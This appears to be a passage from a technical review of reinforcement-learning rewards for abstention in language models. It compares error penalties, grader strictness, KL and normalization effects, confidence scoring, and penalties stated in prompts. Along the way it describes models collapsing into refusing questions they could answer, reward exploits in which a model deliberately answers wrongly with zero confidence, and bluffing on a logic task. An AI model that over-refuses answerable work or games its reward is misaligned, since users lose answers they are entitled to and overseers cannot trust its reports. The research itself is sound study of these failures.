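*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also trained models of two sizes on a single reward, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A response earned 1 if a checking model found nothing in it that contradicted a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned as much as a correct answer, and the reward alone gave the models no reason to answer. The KL penalty and early stopping kept them from abstaining on everything. In long responses, the rate of false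 claims fell by 43% in the smaller model and 39% in the larger, which fits the similar cuts that Wei and colleagues found below 10 billion parameters. But the KL penalty was three times as strong for the smaller model. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, so the two may have trained for different lengths of time.

### Three abstention rewards on one model

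Wei and colleagues varied the abstention reward itself only on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The accuracy column is derived from the other figures.

| r_abs | Answering threshold | Abstention | Hallucination rate | Accuracy (derived) | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% | 34.7 |

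Abstention rose by about 9 points at each step. Going from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per hundred questions and about one right answer, while going from 0 to 0.5 removed only 3.6 wrong answers but about six right ones.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral abstention reward of 0 works best. Their truthfulness score favours that result because, like the neutral reward, it counts a correct answer as +1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. If the score gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with an abstention reward of 0.5 would beat the neutral model, 51.6 to 49.2. If it took away half a point, the neutral model would still beat the model trained at −0.5, 25.2 to 23.1. The case against punishing abstention is therefore stronger than the case against rewarding it.

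Llama's response looks much flatter than those that Jha and colleagues found at 2 and 4 billion parameters, as one would expect if larger models were less sensitive. But Granite, the smaller of their two models, had nearly the same accuracy before training as Llama (47% against 49%), so average accuracy cannot explain the difference, and the two experiments differ in almost everything else. Wei and colleagues used open questions with web pages instead of multiple-choice questions. The model's chance of being right may be high when the pages contain the answer and close to zero when they do not. Few questions would then have a chance between the thresholds set by two different rewards, so changing the reward would have little effect on abstention.

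Abstention depends heavily on the questions, even without any training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to several question sets. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose it for 39% of the items in one set of logic problems, 15% in another and 0.2% in ARC, a set of school science questions. These differences are as large as many of those between models of different sizes.

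### The grader can matter more than the reward

These rewards all depend on the grader recognizing a correct answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the model's hallucination rate fell to 3.6% and its truthfulness score fell to −3.6. The formula above implies that it abstained on 96.4% of questions and answered none correctly.

Rule-based graders usually compare text, so they can reject correct answers that use different words. This raises the answering threshold without any change in r_abs. If a grader rejects a fraction f of correct answers, and no wrong answer gets past it, answering is worthwhile only when

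q(1 − f) > 0.5.

With f = 0.38, answering earns more on average than abstaining only if q is above 0.81. Once f reaches 0.5, even an answer that is certainly right earns no more on average than an abstention.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this effect in 814 training runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", which is equivalent under GRPO to Wei and colleagues' reward. On NQ-open, their grader matched answers against a short answer key and rejected 37–39% of the answers that a more careful check counted as right. Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs collapsed into answering "I don't know" to everything. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, the collapsed models got 4% of the questions right, against 26% for the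 untrained model, so the models had lost knowledge as well as the willingness to answer. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader on the same questions, no run collapsed.

Lenient graders have the opposite effect. On another question set, PopQA, a 9-billion-parameter judge at its normal setting accepted 80% of Llama's answers, and the trained Llama abstained on 1% of new questions. When Yue and Vance tightened the judge until it accepted about 35%, abstention rose to 61%, although the reward for abstaining was the same. That 60-point increase is much larger than any difference between model sizes in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

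Raising the reward had a much smaller effect. With an accurate answer key on PopQA, Yue and Vance increased the reward for "I don't know" from 0.5 to 0.85, equivalent to raising r_abs from 0 to 0.7. Llama's abstention rate rose from 10% to 15%, and Qwen's stayed at 38%. They also left out group normalization in the runs with the higher reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

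A grader's errors can also concentrate on one topic. The strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, Llama declined 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly, but it still named the capitals of present-day states. When it could not say "I don't know", it still answered 94% of the declined questions correctly. An overall abstention rate would not reveal over-caution on a single topic.

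Yue and Vance could largely predict a model's abstention rate from the share of answers that its grader accepted. A curve fitted to Qwen also worked for Llama and for two of three smaller models. This suggests that the grader's strictness matters more than size, at least below 10 billion parameters. A fair comparison between sizes therefore needs a grader that is equally strict with each model. Wei and colleagues graded their tests with Llama3.3-70B, which was also the largest Llama model they trained. Two other graders gave similar results, but Wei and colleagues checked this only for the 8-billion-parameter model.

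### Whether training can stand in for scale

Without special training, larger models don't seem better at admitting ignorance. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about Minecraft features, including some too recent for the models to know about or find in the documents they could search. Larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but size was not significantly associated with how often a model admitted that it lacked the information to answer the others.

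Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to abstain on unanswerable questions, such as those lacking a necessary condition. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples and then used GRPO, with a reward that depended on whether the question was answerable. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable one, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. The right format earned a separate point.

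The penalty of −1 is meant to prevent over-caution. Suppose the model has an even chance of solving a question if it is answerable, and would explain the gap correctly if it is not. Ignoring the format point, it should abstain when the question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable. Without the penalty, the cut-off would be 33%. In line with this, Liang and colleagues found that the model declined fewer answerable questions as the penalty grew, from 36% with no penalty to 23% at −0.5 and 20% at −1.

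The table compares the trained model with models without that training. The derived difference between a model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions measures how well it separates the two.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Difference (derived) | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 9.4% | 18.8% | −9.4 | 48.8% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 47.7 | 57.2% |
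| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 12.7% | 34.5 | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.9% | 11.5% | 45.4 | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with five examples in the prompt | 66.2% | 15.0% | 51.2 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 10.9% | 47.5 | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 8.5% | 43.7 | 78.6% |

Abstain-R1 declined more of the unanswerable questions than any other model here, including the much larger DeepSeek models. It also declined more of the answerable ones, so the gap between its two refusal rates only matches DeepSeek-V3's. Training made up for the model's small size in recognizing unanswerable questions, but not in answering the rest.

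The test questions came from the same sources as the worked examples used in fine-tuning. On Abstain-QA, which was not used in training, the difference was 23 points for Abstain-R1 and about 26 for the untrained 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, so the larger models kept a small lead.

With five examples in its prompt and no additional training, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed Abstain-R1 on the main test. The same kind of prompt raised the untrained 3-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%, so the model already had much of this ability before reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues trained only the smallest model, so it is unknown how much their reward would change a 32-billion-parameter model's behavior.

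## Error penalties that teach a model to answer nothing

Wei and colleagues used rewards equivalent to an error penalty of 1. Che and colleagues showed that a developer who raises the penalty to get more reliable answers can end up with a model that refuses almost everything, including questions it gets right about 95% of the time. In their experiments this happened within ten updates at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and only the larger model recovered.

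### Why the KL penalty does not help

Che and colleagues treat a response as two steps. The model first decides whether to answer and then, if it does, writes the answer. It answers with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

where v is a number that the network computes from the question. A v of 2 gives an answer probability of 88%, a v of 0 gives 50%, and a v of −7 gives about 0.1%.

If the answer would be right with probability q, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average and abstaining earns 0. The expected reward is therefore σ(v) · m, and its slope with respect to v is

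σ′(v) · m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)).

This slope sets how far an update moves v. The factor σ′(v) is largest, at 0.25, when the model answers half the time. At an answer probability of 0.1% it is about 0.001, because only about one sample in a thousand contains an answer to learn from.

The KL penalty looks like a safeguard, since it charges the policy for moving away from a starting model that answered freely. But its pull on v is

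−β · σ′(v) · (v − v₀)

where v₀ is the starting value of v. The same factor appears again, so the pull back towards answering fades along with the reward signal.

For example, suppose λ is 4.5, 80% of the training questions are hard (q = 0.25) and 20% are easy (q = 0.95). Answering a hard question earns −3.13 on average, and answering an easy one earns +0.73. A model averages −2.36 per question if it answers everything, 0 if it refuses everything, and about 0.15 if it answers only the easy questions, which is the best policy. If the model used a single v for all questions, training would push v down. With β = 0.04, the KL penalty would stop the decline only when v was 59 below its starting value, where the probability of answering is around 10⁻²⁵.

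The total KL penalty for never answering is also small. If a model starts by answering 88% of the time, moving to refusing everything produces a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which lowers the reward by 0.08 at β = 0.04. Using a simulated model, Che and colleagues calculated that refusing everything scores better than this starting policy unless β exceeds 0.116. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β.

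Standard training averages the KL penalty over the policy's responses. Averaging it over the starting model's responses would work better, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero. This would keep the model answering, though at a low rate. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, does not help, because its effect fades as the standard KL penalty's does.

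The slope also determines how fast the model stops answering. Once the answer probability p is small, each update changes v by an amount proportional to p, and a given change in v changes p by an amount also proportional to p. So p falls at a rate proportional to p² and shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. The average reward rises towards zero at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In the example it would climb from −2.36 to nearly 0, and a perfect policy would finish only 0.15 higher, so the reward curve would look like successful training to a developer.

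### The conditions for collapse

In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it.

A model learns to answer nothing only if answering everything loses reward on average, meaning that the average q is below the answering threshold. Whether this happens depends on both the model's accuracy and the penalty. In one simulation with an average accuracy of 55%, training found the best policy at λ = 1 and collapsed at λ = 4.5. The highest penalty at which a model breaks even by answering everything equals its ratio of right to wrong answers. Che and colleagues examined four frontier models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and this ratio ranged from 0.73 to 1.17. They conclude that no single penalty is safe for training every model. A larger model is usually more accurate on a given set of questions,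 so it can be trained with a higher penalty, but it loses this advantage if the developer trains it on harder questions.

Collapse also requires the questions to share what Che and colleagues call a bounded readout. The readout is the model's internal signal of how likely it is to be right. It feeds into v and stays within a fixed range. If every question had its own v, there would be no collapse. In the example, v would settle 18 above its starting value for easy questions and 78 below it for hard ones. A real network computes v for all questions with the same parameters, so an update that makes it refuse hard questions also makes it refuse easy ones. The network can undo this by giving the readout more weight, but in the theory that weight grows only with the logarithm of training time.

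Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of sharing directly, although they trained models to say whether a program was correct or buggy, not when to abstain. According to the models' gradients, an update on correct programs would shift the verdict on a buggy program 0.89 to 0.99 times as far as an update on other buggy programs would. This ratio would be 0 if the models handled the two groups independently. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on buggy programs alone, the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to 0% in 30 steps.

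Model size might matter. If larger models separated easy questions from hard ones more cleanly, updates on the hard ones would do less damage. Bottman and Oblomkov's models had 3 to 3.8 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show a trend.

Finally, abstaining has to be a discrete choice between answering and refusing. A model that always answers and gives a confidence level with each answer keeps receiving information about how often it is right.

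A model that meets all three conditions at the start of training can still avoid collapse if it becomes accurate enough, as happened in one of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs on grade-school mathematics. Che and colleagues simulated a model whose accuracy could also improve, but much more slowly. It collapsed before it was accurate enough for answering everything to earn more reward than answering nothing. Reaching that accuracy took almost three times as long as the collapse.

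### An effective penalty of 1

Group normalization causes a separate problem, mentioned earlier: the size of the penalty stops mattering once answers are rare. As before, λ = 4.5 and the threshold is 0.82. The question has q = 0.7, and in a group of eight samples, seven abstain and one answers. The table shows what that answer receives.

| | If right (70%) | If wrong (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
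| Reward | +1 | −4.5 | −0.65 |
| Advantage without division by the standard deviation | +0.88 | −3.94 | −0.57 |
| Advantage with division by the standard deviation | +2.65 | −2.65 | +1.06 |

Without the division, the average advantage is negative and training discourages answering, as the designer intended. The division makes a wrong answer count as much as a right one, as if λ were 1, and training then encourages answering.

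When answers are common, the average push on the affected questions (those with q between 0.5 and 0.82) is towards abstaining, as intended. Training therefore lowers the answer rate on these questions until groups contain only about one answer each, then holds it there, at roughly one divided by the group size. Increasing the group size from 8 to 64 would make the model answer them far less often, while changing the penalty would have much less effect.

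Normalization weakens the penalty's effect even before answers become rare. Che and colleagues calculated the push towards abstaining on a question with q = 0.3, in groups of 256, when the model answers 5% of the time. Raising λ from 4.5 to 200 strengthened the push by only 12%. Without the division, the push would have become 49 times as strong.

These predictions were tested by training a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen Qwen2.5 model. When answers were rarer than one per group, the push did not depend on λ. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 moved the answer rate at which this began by a factor of 3.79, compared with a predicted factor of about 4.

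Some training methods discard groups whose rewards are all the same and draw new ones. If a model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of its groups of eight contain only abstentions, so these methods must draw more than a hundred times as many samples per update. Each update then has a larger effect, but Che and colleagues prove that the expected effect of the reward per sample stays the same, so discarding groups cannot prevent the collapse.

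Dropping the division restores the intended penalty, but it does not prevent the collapse either. Che and colleagues trained full language models without the division, and those models still collapsed.

### The runs at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with three random seeds and Qwen2.5-7B with one, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They chose 80% of the questions from those the model got right 15% to 35% of the time and 20% from those it got right at least 90% of the time, so that answering everything would lose reward. The first token had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, which let them read the probability of answering directly from the model. A refusal ended the response. The appendix gives the answering threshold as 0.818, which corresponds to λ = 4.5.

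Each seed had a control run in which the hard questions gave no reward signal and everything else stayed the same, including the KL term and the random draws. The table shows the median answer probability on easy questions.

| | 1.5B, penalty | 1.5B, control | 7B, penalty | 7B, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Before training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| After 10 steps | 0.004 to 0.008 | 1.000 | collapsed, then about 0.0001 for some 6,000 steps | 0.930 |
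| After about 8,000 steps | below 0.00002 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.000 |

The control runs show that the reward on hard questions caused the model to refuse easy ones. At the end of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the reward gradient on a fixed batch of questions was exactly 0, compared with 108 in the control, and the gradient of the KL term was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The smaller model could still answer correctly. When Che and colleagues forced it to answer 500 easy questions held out of training, its average accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%. Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar in a 3-billion-parameter model that had stopped giving honest verdicts on a logic task. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations could still distinguish the task's two kinds of problem, although the model gave the same verdict on both.

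By contrast, the collapsed models in Yue and Vance's experiments had also lost knowledge. The results may differ because refusals in Che and colleagues' runs ended after a single token, so training on them may have changed little besides whether the model answered.

Che and colleagues' setup favours collapse. They built the question mix to satisfy the first of their conditions, made the model decide in its first token whether to answer or refuse, and tested one model family on short questions. Their proofs do not cover ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to answer and to refuse, so the evidence for those models comes only from the experiments. They did not test refusals in free text, but Bottman and Oblomkov's model, which refused in free text on grade-school mathematics, also collapsed. At the highest penalty, answers disappeared from its training samples between steps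 40 and 80 in both runs.

### What one run can show about scale

The 7-billion-parameter run shows that a model of this size can collapse and that the collapse is not always permanent. The model collapsed by step 10 even though it started out cautious. Before training, it answered 51% of the easy questions when it had the option to decline, compared with 91% when it did not.

This result doesn't show that larger models recover more easily. The larger model recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and the runs ended at about 8,000. Both models would have looked permanently collapsed if Che and colleagues had stopped at 6,000 steps. With more training, the smaller model might have recovered too.

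In their theory, small differences can greatly change how long recovery takes. A collapsed model recovers by concentrating its few remaining answers on questions it is likely to get right, until the rewards for answering exceed the penalties. In simulations at λ = 4.5, a model with a moderately informative confidence signal began answering again after about 33,000 units of training time, while models with a weaker or stronger signal had not recovered after 10 million. At λ = 4, however, the model with the strongest signal recovered first, after about 7,400 units. With this much variation, a second 7-billion-parameter run could easily have remained collapsed.

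The two models also differed in ways other than size. The larger one started with an answer probability of 0.555 instead of 1.000, and Che and colleagues selected the questions separately for each model. At its lowest, the larger model still answered about once in 10,000 samples, while the smaller model's runs ended with rates between about one in 60,000 and one in 2.7 million. Those rare answers gave the larger model something to learn from. Its higher answer rate could be an effect of size or just of where this one run happened to settle.

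The recovery was also incomplete. The median answer probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions it could answer.

A better test would train models of three or four sizes from one family, with several seeds per size. All the models would start with the same answer rate, and training would continue well beyond 8,000 steps.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

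Che and colleagues propose taking the decision to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the developer sets a threshold and withholds answers whose confidence falls below it. The developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

The reward for the confidence has to be a proper scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which trains models in a similar way, defines this as a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. Che and colleagues use the Brier score and add a reward for correctness:

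r = αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on correctness. The slope of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(q − c). If the model reports zero confidence on a question with q = 0.95, the slope is 1.9, so training pushes the confidence up strongly. For a model that almost never answers, the corresponding slope under an error penalty is close to zero.

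The correctness reward is needed to keep a model from answering wrongly on purpose. Without it (α = 0), a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports it honestly earns 0.79 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence earns 1. With α = 2, the honest model earns 1.39 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 1. Che and colleagues show that α must be above 1, because at 1 a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no incentive to start improving. The danger may be smaller in practice. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, the experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* included rewards a model could exploit this way, but gave no concrete evidence that any model did so when training rewarded correctness and calibration together.

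Scoring a model's confidence during training is like training it on every error penalty at once, except that the model always has to answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a Brier-type reward by averaging an abstention reward over all possible answering thresholds. Suppose that at threshold t a right answer earns 2(1 − t), a wrong one loses 2t and abstaining earns 0, and that the model answers whenever its confidence c is above t. Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one loses c². This equals the reward above with α = 1, apart from a constant.

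Che and colleagues trained both sizes this way, with α = 2 and the same mix of questions. Coverage here is the share of easy questions with a reported confidence above 0.818.

| | 1.5B (three runs) | 7B (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before | 47% | 42% |
| Coverage after about 8,000 steps | 78% to 81% | 98% |
| Accuracy after | 69% | 94% |
| Brier error after (0 is perfect) | 0.22 | 0.05 |

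Neither model collapsed, and the larger one did much better. In the smaller model, about a fifth of the easy questions still fell below the threshold. Results also depended on the optimizer and the length of training. With a different optimizer and 3,000 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 60% coverage.

Before training, the larger model's confidence estimates had about a ninth of the smaller model's squared error on the questions used to fit them. But fewer of its easy questions passed the 0.818 threshold at first, so a developer could not have skipped the training and relied on the larger model's initial confidence.

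In these runs, a small extra component estimated confidence from the model's internal state after the question. Che and colleagues did not test confidence the model states in words, and they cite evidence that such statements track how committed a model is to an answer more than whether the answer is right. They also limit their claims to answers a program can grade, since a language-model judge that gives credit for hedged answers would distort the score.

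The reward also has to distinguish between low confidences, even though the developer will withhold every answer below the threshold. When Che and colleagues simulated a reward that treated all confidences below the threshold the same, the slope there became zero and the model's confidence settled at the threshold instead of at the true probability.

A developer who wants the model itself to abstain could start with a mild penalty and raise it later. Bottman and Oblomkov tried a similar schedule on their logic task, where a bluff always earned a fixed reward. They first trained a model for 100 steps with honest attempts earning, on average, three times as much as bluffs, then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated from the starting model's success rate. Over the next 100 steps, the model gave the honest verdict on 89% to 99% of problems. Four runs that used the lower ratio from the start fell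 to between 6% and 48% before recovering. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this schedule only once, and not with abstention.

### Why a penalty of 1 has worked

Wei and colleagues' models abstained more after training but did not collapse into answering nothing. Che and colleagues point out that this training used a penalty of λ = 1. Group normalization replaces the chosen penalty with 1 when answers are rare, so it left this penalty unchanged. Che and colleagues also suggest that the models may not have lost reward by answering every question, because they could read retrieved web pages.

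Wei and colleagues' figures mostly support this explanation. Before training, their six models were right on between 50% and 69% of the test questions they answered, and break-even was 50%. The 32- and 70-billion-parameter models were well above break-even. They would have been right on 56% and 59% of all questions even if they had answered every question they declined and got it wrong. The smaller models were much closer to break-even, and abstention rose most in the closest, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen. The larger models' accuracy could therefore have protected them from collapse without any direct effect of size.

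Che and colleagues add that a rising average reward does not rule out collapse, because the reward also rises as a model collapses. This concern does not apply to Wei and colleagues' models, which still answered between 54% and 76% of the test questions after training.

However, a penalty of 1 is not always safe. An overly strict grader marks some correct answers wrong, so a model that is right more than half the time can still lose reward by answering everything. Most of Yue and Vance's Qwen runs with such a grader collapsed.

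## Error penalties stated in the prompt

Outside researchers cannot retrain a closed frontier model under different rewards, but they can describe the rewards in the prompt and count how often the model abstains. Two teams told frontier models that they would lose as many as 100 points for a wrong answer, and most of the models still answered nearly every question. These results don't show how the models would respond to training with such a penalty.

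### Why this is a different measurement

Training can include the error penalty λ in the reward calculation without stating it in the prompt. The penalty then influences the model's parameters over hundreds of updates. A penalty stated in the prompt changes no parameters, so to respond well, the model has to estimate its chance of being right, compare that with the answering threshold of λ/(1 + λ), and decide whether to answer, all within one response.

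A model could be insensitive to penalties stated in the prompt but very sensitive to penalties applied during training, or the reverse. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so if they responded more to stated penalties, better instruction following alone could explain it.

### Eleven models and a 100-point penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested eleven models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 235B and Kimi K2. They told the model to maximize its expected reward, where a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. In a control prompt, they allowed "I don't know" but mentioned no points.

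On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. They got 85% to 96% of the problems right. With a 100-point penalty per error, a model that answers everything and is right 96% of the time averages about −3 points per problem, while one that always abstains scores 0.

No model abstained in about 70,000 responses on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, although between 6% and 36% of answers were wrong. The same models sometimes chose "I don't know" on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with the same prompt format, so it would be worth checking whether the program misread the MedQA responses.

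Models reacted clearly to the penalty only on GPQA. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions in the control and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100, the largest change of any model. DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. At that penalty the confidence threshold for answering is 0.99, so both models should have abstained on almost every question.

Perhaps the models were simply overconfident. A model that puts its chance of being right at 99.5% is following the rule when it answers, even if that estimate is wrong. One published transcript doesn't fit this explanation. On a salary problem with a 5-point penalty, DeepSeek-V3 noted in its reasoning that the problem was ambiguous, described declining as the safest choice and wrote "I don't know". It then gave an incorrect number.

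### Newer models and their own stated confidence

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, to state their confidence as well as decide whether to answer. This let them distinguish overconfidence from indifference to the penalty. Neither confidence nor abstention changed much as the stated penalty rose to 100. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

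Two of the models, GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano, are from the same family. The table gives their average scores at penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstains would score 0.

| | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 51% | 67% |
| Decisions consistent with stated confidence | 19% | 26% |
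| Score from the model's own decisions | −0.69 | −0.54 |
| Score if a program applies the threshold to stated confidence | −0.004 | −0.09 |

At these penalties the threshold is at least 0.91, so both models usually answered even when their stated confidence was too low to justify answering. GPT-5-mini lost fewer points, but a more accurate model would do so even if it ignored the penalty. When a program decided whether to answer instead, the smaller model scored higher because its confidence was lower and the program withheld nearly all of its answers. Even then, none of the ten models scored above 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may also differ from whatever internal estimate guides a model's decision.

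These averages don't show how much each model's abstention changed as the penalty rose, which is needed to compare sensitivity. Results from Mohamadi and colleagues give mixed hints about whether larger models are more sensitive. GPT-4o reacted more than GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested, was among those that reacted least. OpenAI and Google do not publish parameter counts for these models, so the size comparisons here are based on product names and prices.

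### Stating a reward for abstaining

Frontier models react to some descriptions of payoffs. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The first prompt stated +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, asked for a confidence figure, and allowed "I don't know" without giving it a value. The second added a payoff of 0.4 for "I don't know". The third kept these payoffs and added five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. The table shows coverage for GPT-5 mini and four other models.

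| Model | No stated abstention payoff | Payoff of 0.4 | Payoff of 0.4 and principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 84.8% | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.8% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 85.0% | 83.9% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.1% | 77.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.1% | 57.0% | about 50% (derived) |

The payoff of 0.4 cut coverage by 16 points in both GPT-5 mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but by only 1 point in Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. These drops have no obvious relation to model size. The OpenAI model may not have been GPT-5 mini, because the appendix lists the identifier of GPT-5.5 beside that name. It ran with minimal reasoning effort, which may have limited its ability to work out a threshold.

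GPT-5 mini's extra abstentions were mostly well chosen. Zong and colleagues made the model guess after each abstention, which showed whether it would have been right. Under the first prompt, the model declined 25% of the questions it would have got wrong and 4% of those it would have got right. Under the third, those rates rose to 64% and 19%. Even so, the answers it gave earned an average of 0.29 points each, less than the 0.4 it would have received for declining.

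Whether there was a payoff mattered much more than its size. Raising the payoff from 0.2 to 0.8 moved the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 but reduced coverage only from 68.8% to 64.8%. The pattern is clearer at more extreme values. The last column is derived from the paper's error rates, except in the first and third rows.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
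| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 68.9% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | about 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 69.4% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | above 1 | about 43% |

Increasing the penalty for errors a hundredfold had no visible effect. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, abstaining was always the better choice, but GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions. It responded to the large reward for abstaining without calculating that it should always abstain.

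Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 also had little effect. Coverage stayed between 64% and 69% when the prompt stated the abstention payoff, and between 51% and 58% when it also included the principles. Coverage should stay constant under the threshold rule, but it would also stay constant if the model ignored the payoffs, and the results for extreme payoffs suggest that this is closer to what happened.

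Changing the prompt's wording had larger effects than most changes to its numbers. Adding the five principles cut GPT-5 mini's coverage by another 12.5 points without changing any payoff. A plain prompt that asked the model to say "I don't know" if it truly did not know, with no payoffs or confidence figure, lowered its coverage to 29%, and Llama-3-8B's to 0.2%. Abstention therefore depends on the questions and on how the prompt presents the option to abstain, so its near-absence in the earlier tests is not a fixed property of frontier models.

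### The same penalties used in training

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained models with error penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which the model has to work out which of five, six or seven people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Each run used a different λ but the same prompt, which allowed "I don't know" and did not mention the penalty. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without group normalization, so the size of the penalty still affected training.

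| λ | Wrong answers | Abstention, easy puzzles | Abstention, hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 15% | near 0 | near 0 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | below 2% | 5–10% | 60–95% |
| 10 | below 1% | about 10% | above 95% |
| 20 | none | 100% | 100% |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model went from answering everything to answering nothing as the penalty used in training rose, while much larger models hardly reacted to a penalty of 100 stated in the prompt. Because training with a penalty and stating one in the prompt are different interventions, this contrast gives no reason to think that small models are more sensitive.

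At λ = 10, the model nearly collapsed in the way Che and colleagues described. It declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only about 10% by step 300. Training lasted 312 steps. The model trained at λ = 20 may have been in a longer version of the same temporary drop in attempts, and a longer run might have ended differently.

The length limit may have caused some of the abstention. A response that ran past 4,096 tokens or broke the format received a penalty of λ/2, and at the start about 90% of responses to hard puzzles were too long. A short "I don't know" avoided both this penalty and the one for a wrong answer, and raising λ increased both.

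The effect was more gradual on harder mathematics. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition problems, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost zero to 34%. The two Qwen models had different tasks, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to model size. Training on medical questions produced a similar trade-off, which carried over to MedQA, where the frontier models had never abstained.

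### Training a model to follow the stated number

A developer might prefer one model that adjusts to whatever penalty is stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-4B by drawing the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each training problem, stating it in the prompt and using it in the reward. The trained model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better overall than the adjustable one. This suggests that the adjustable model had mostly learned to handle an average penalty.

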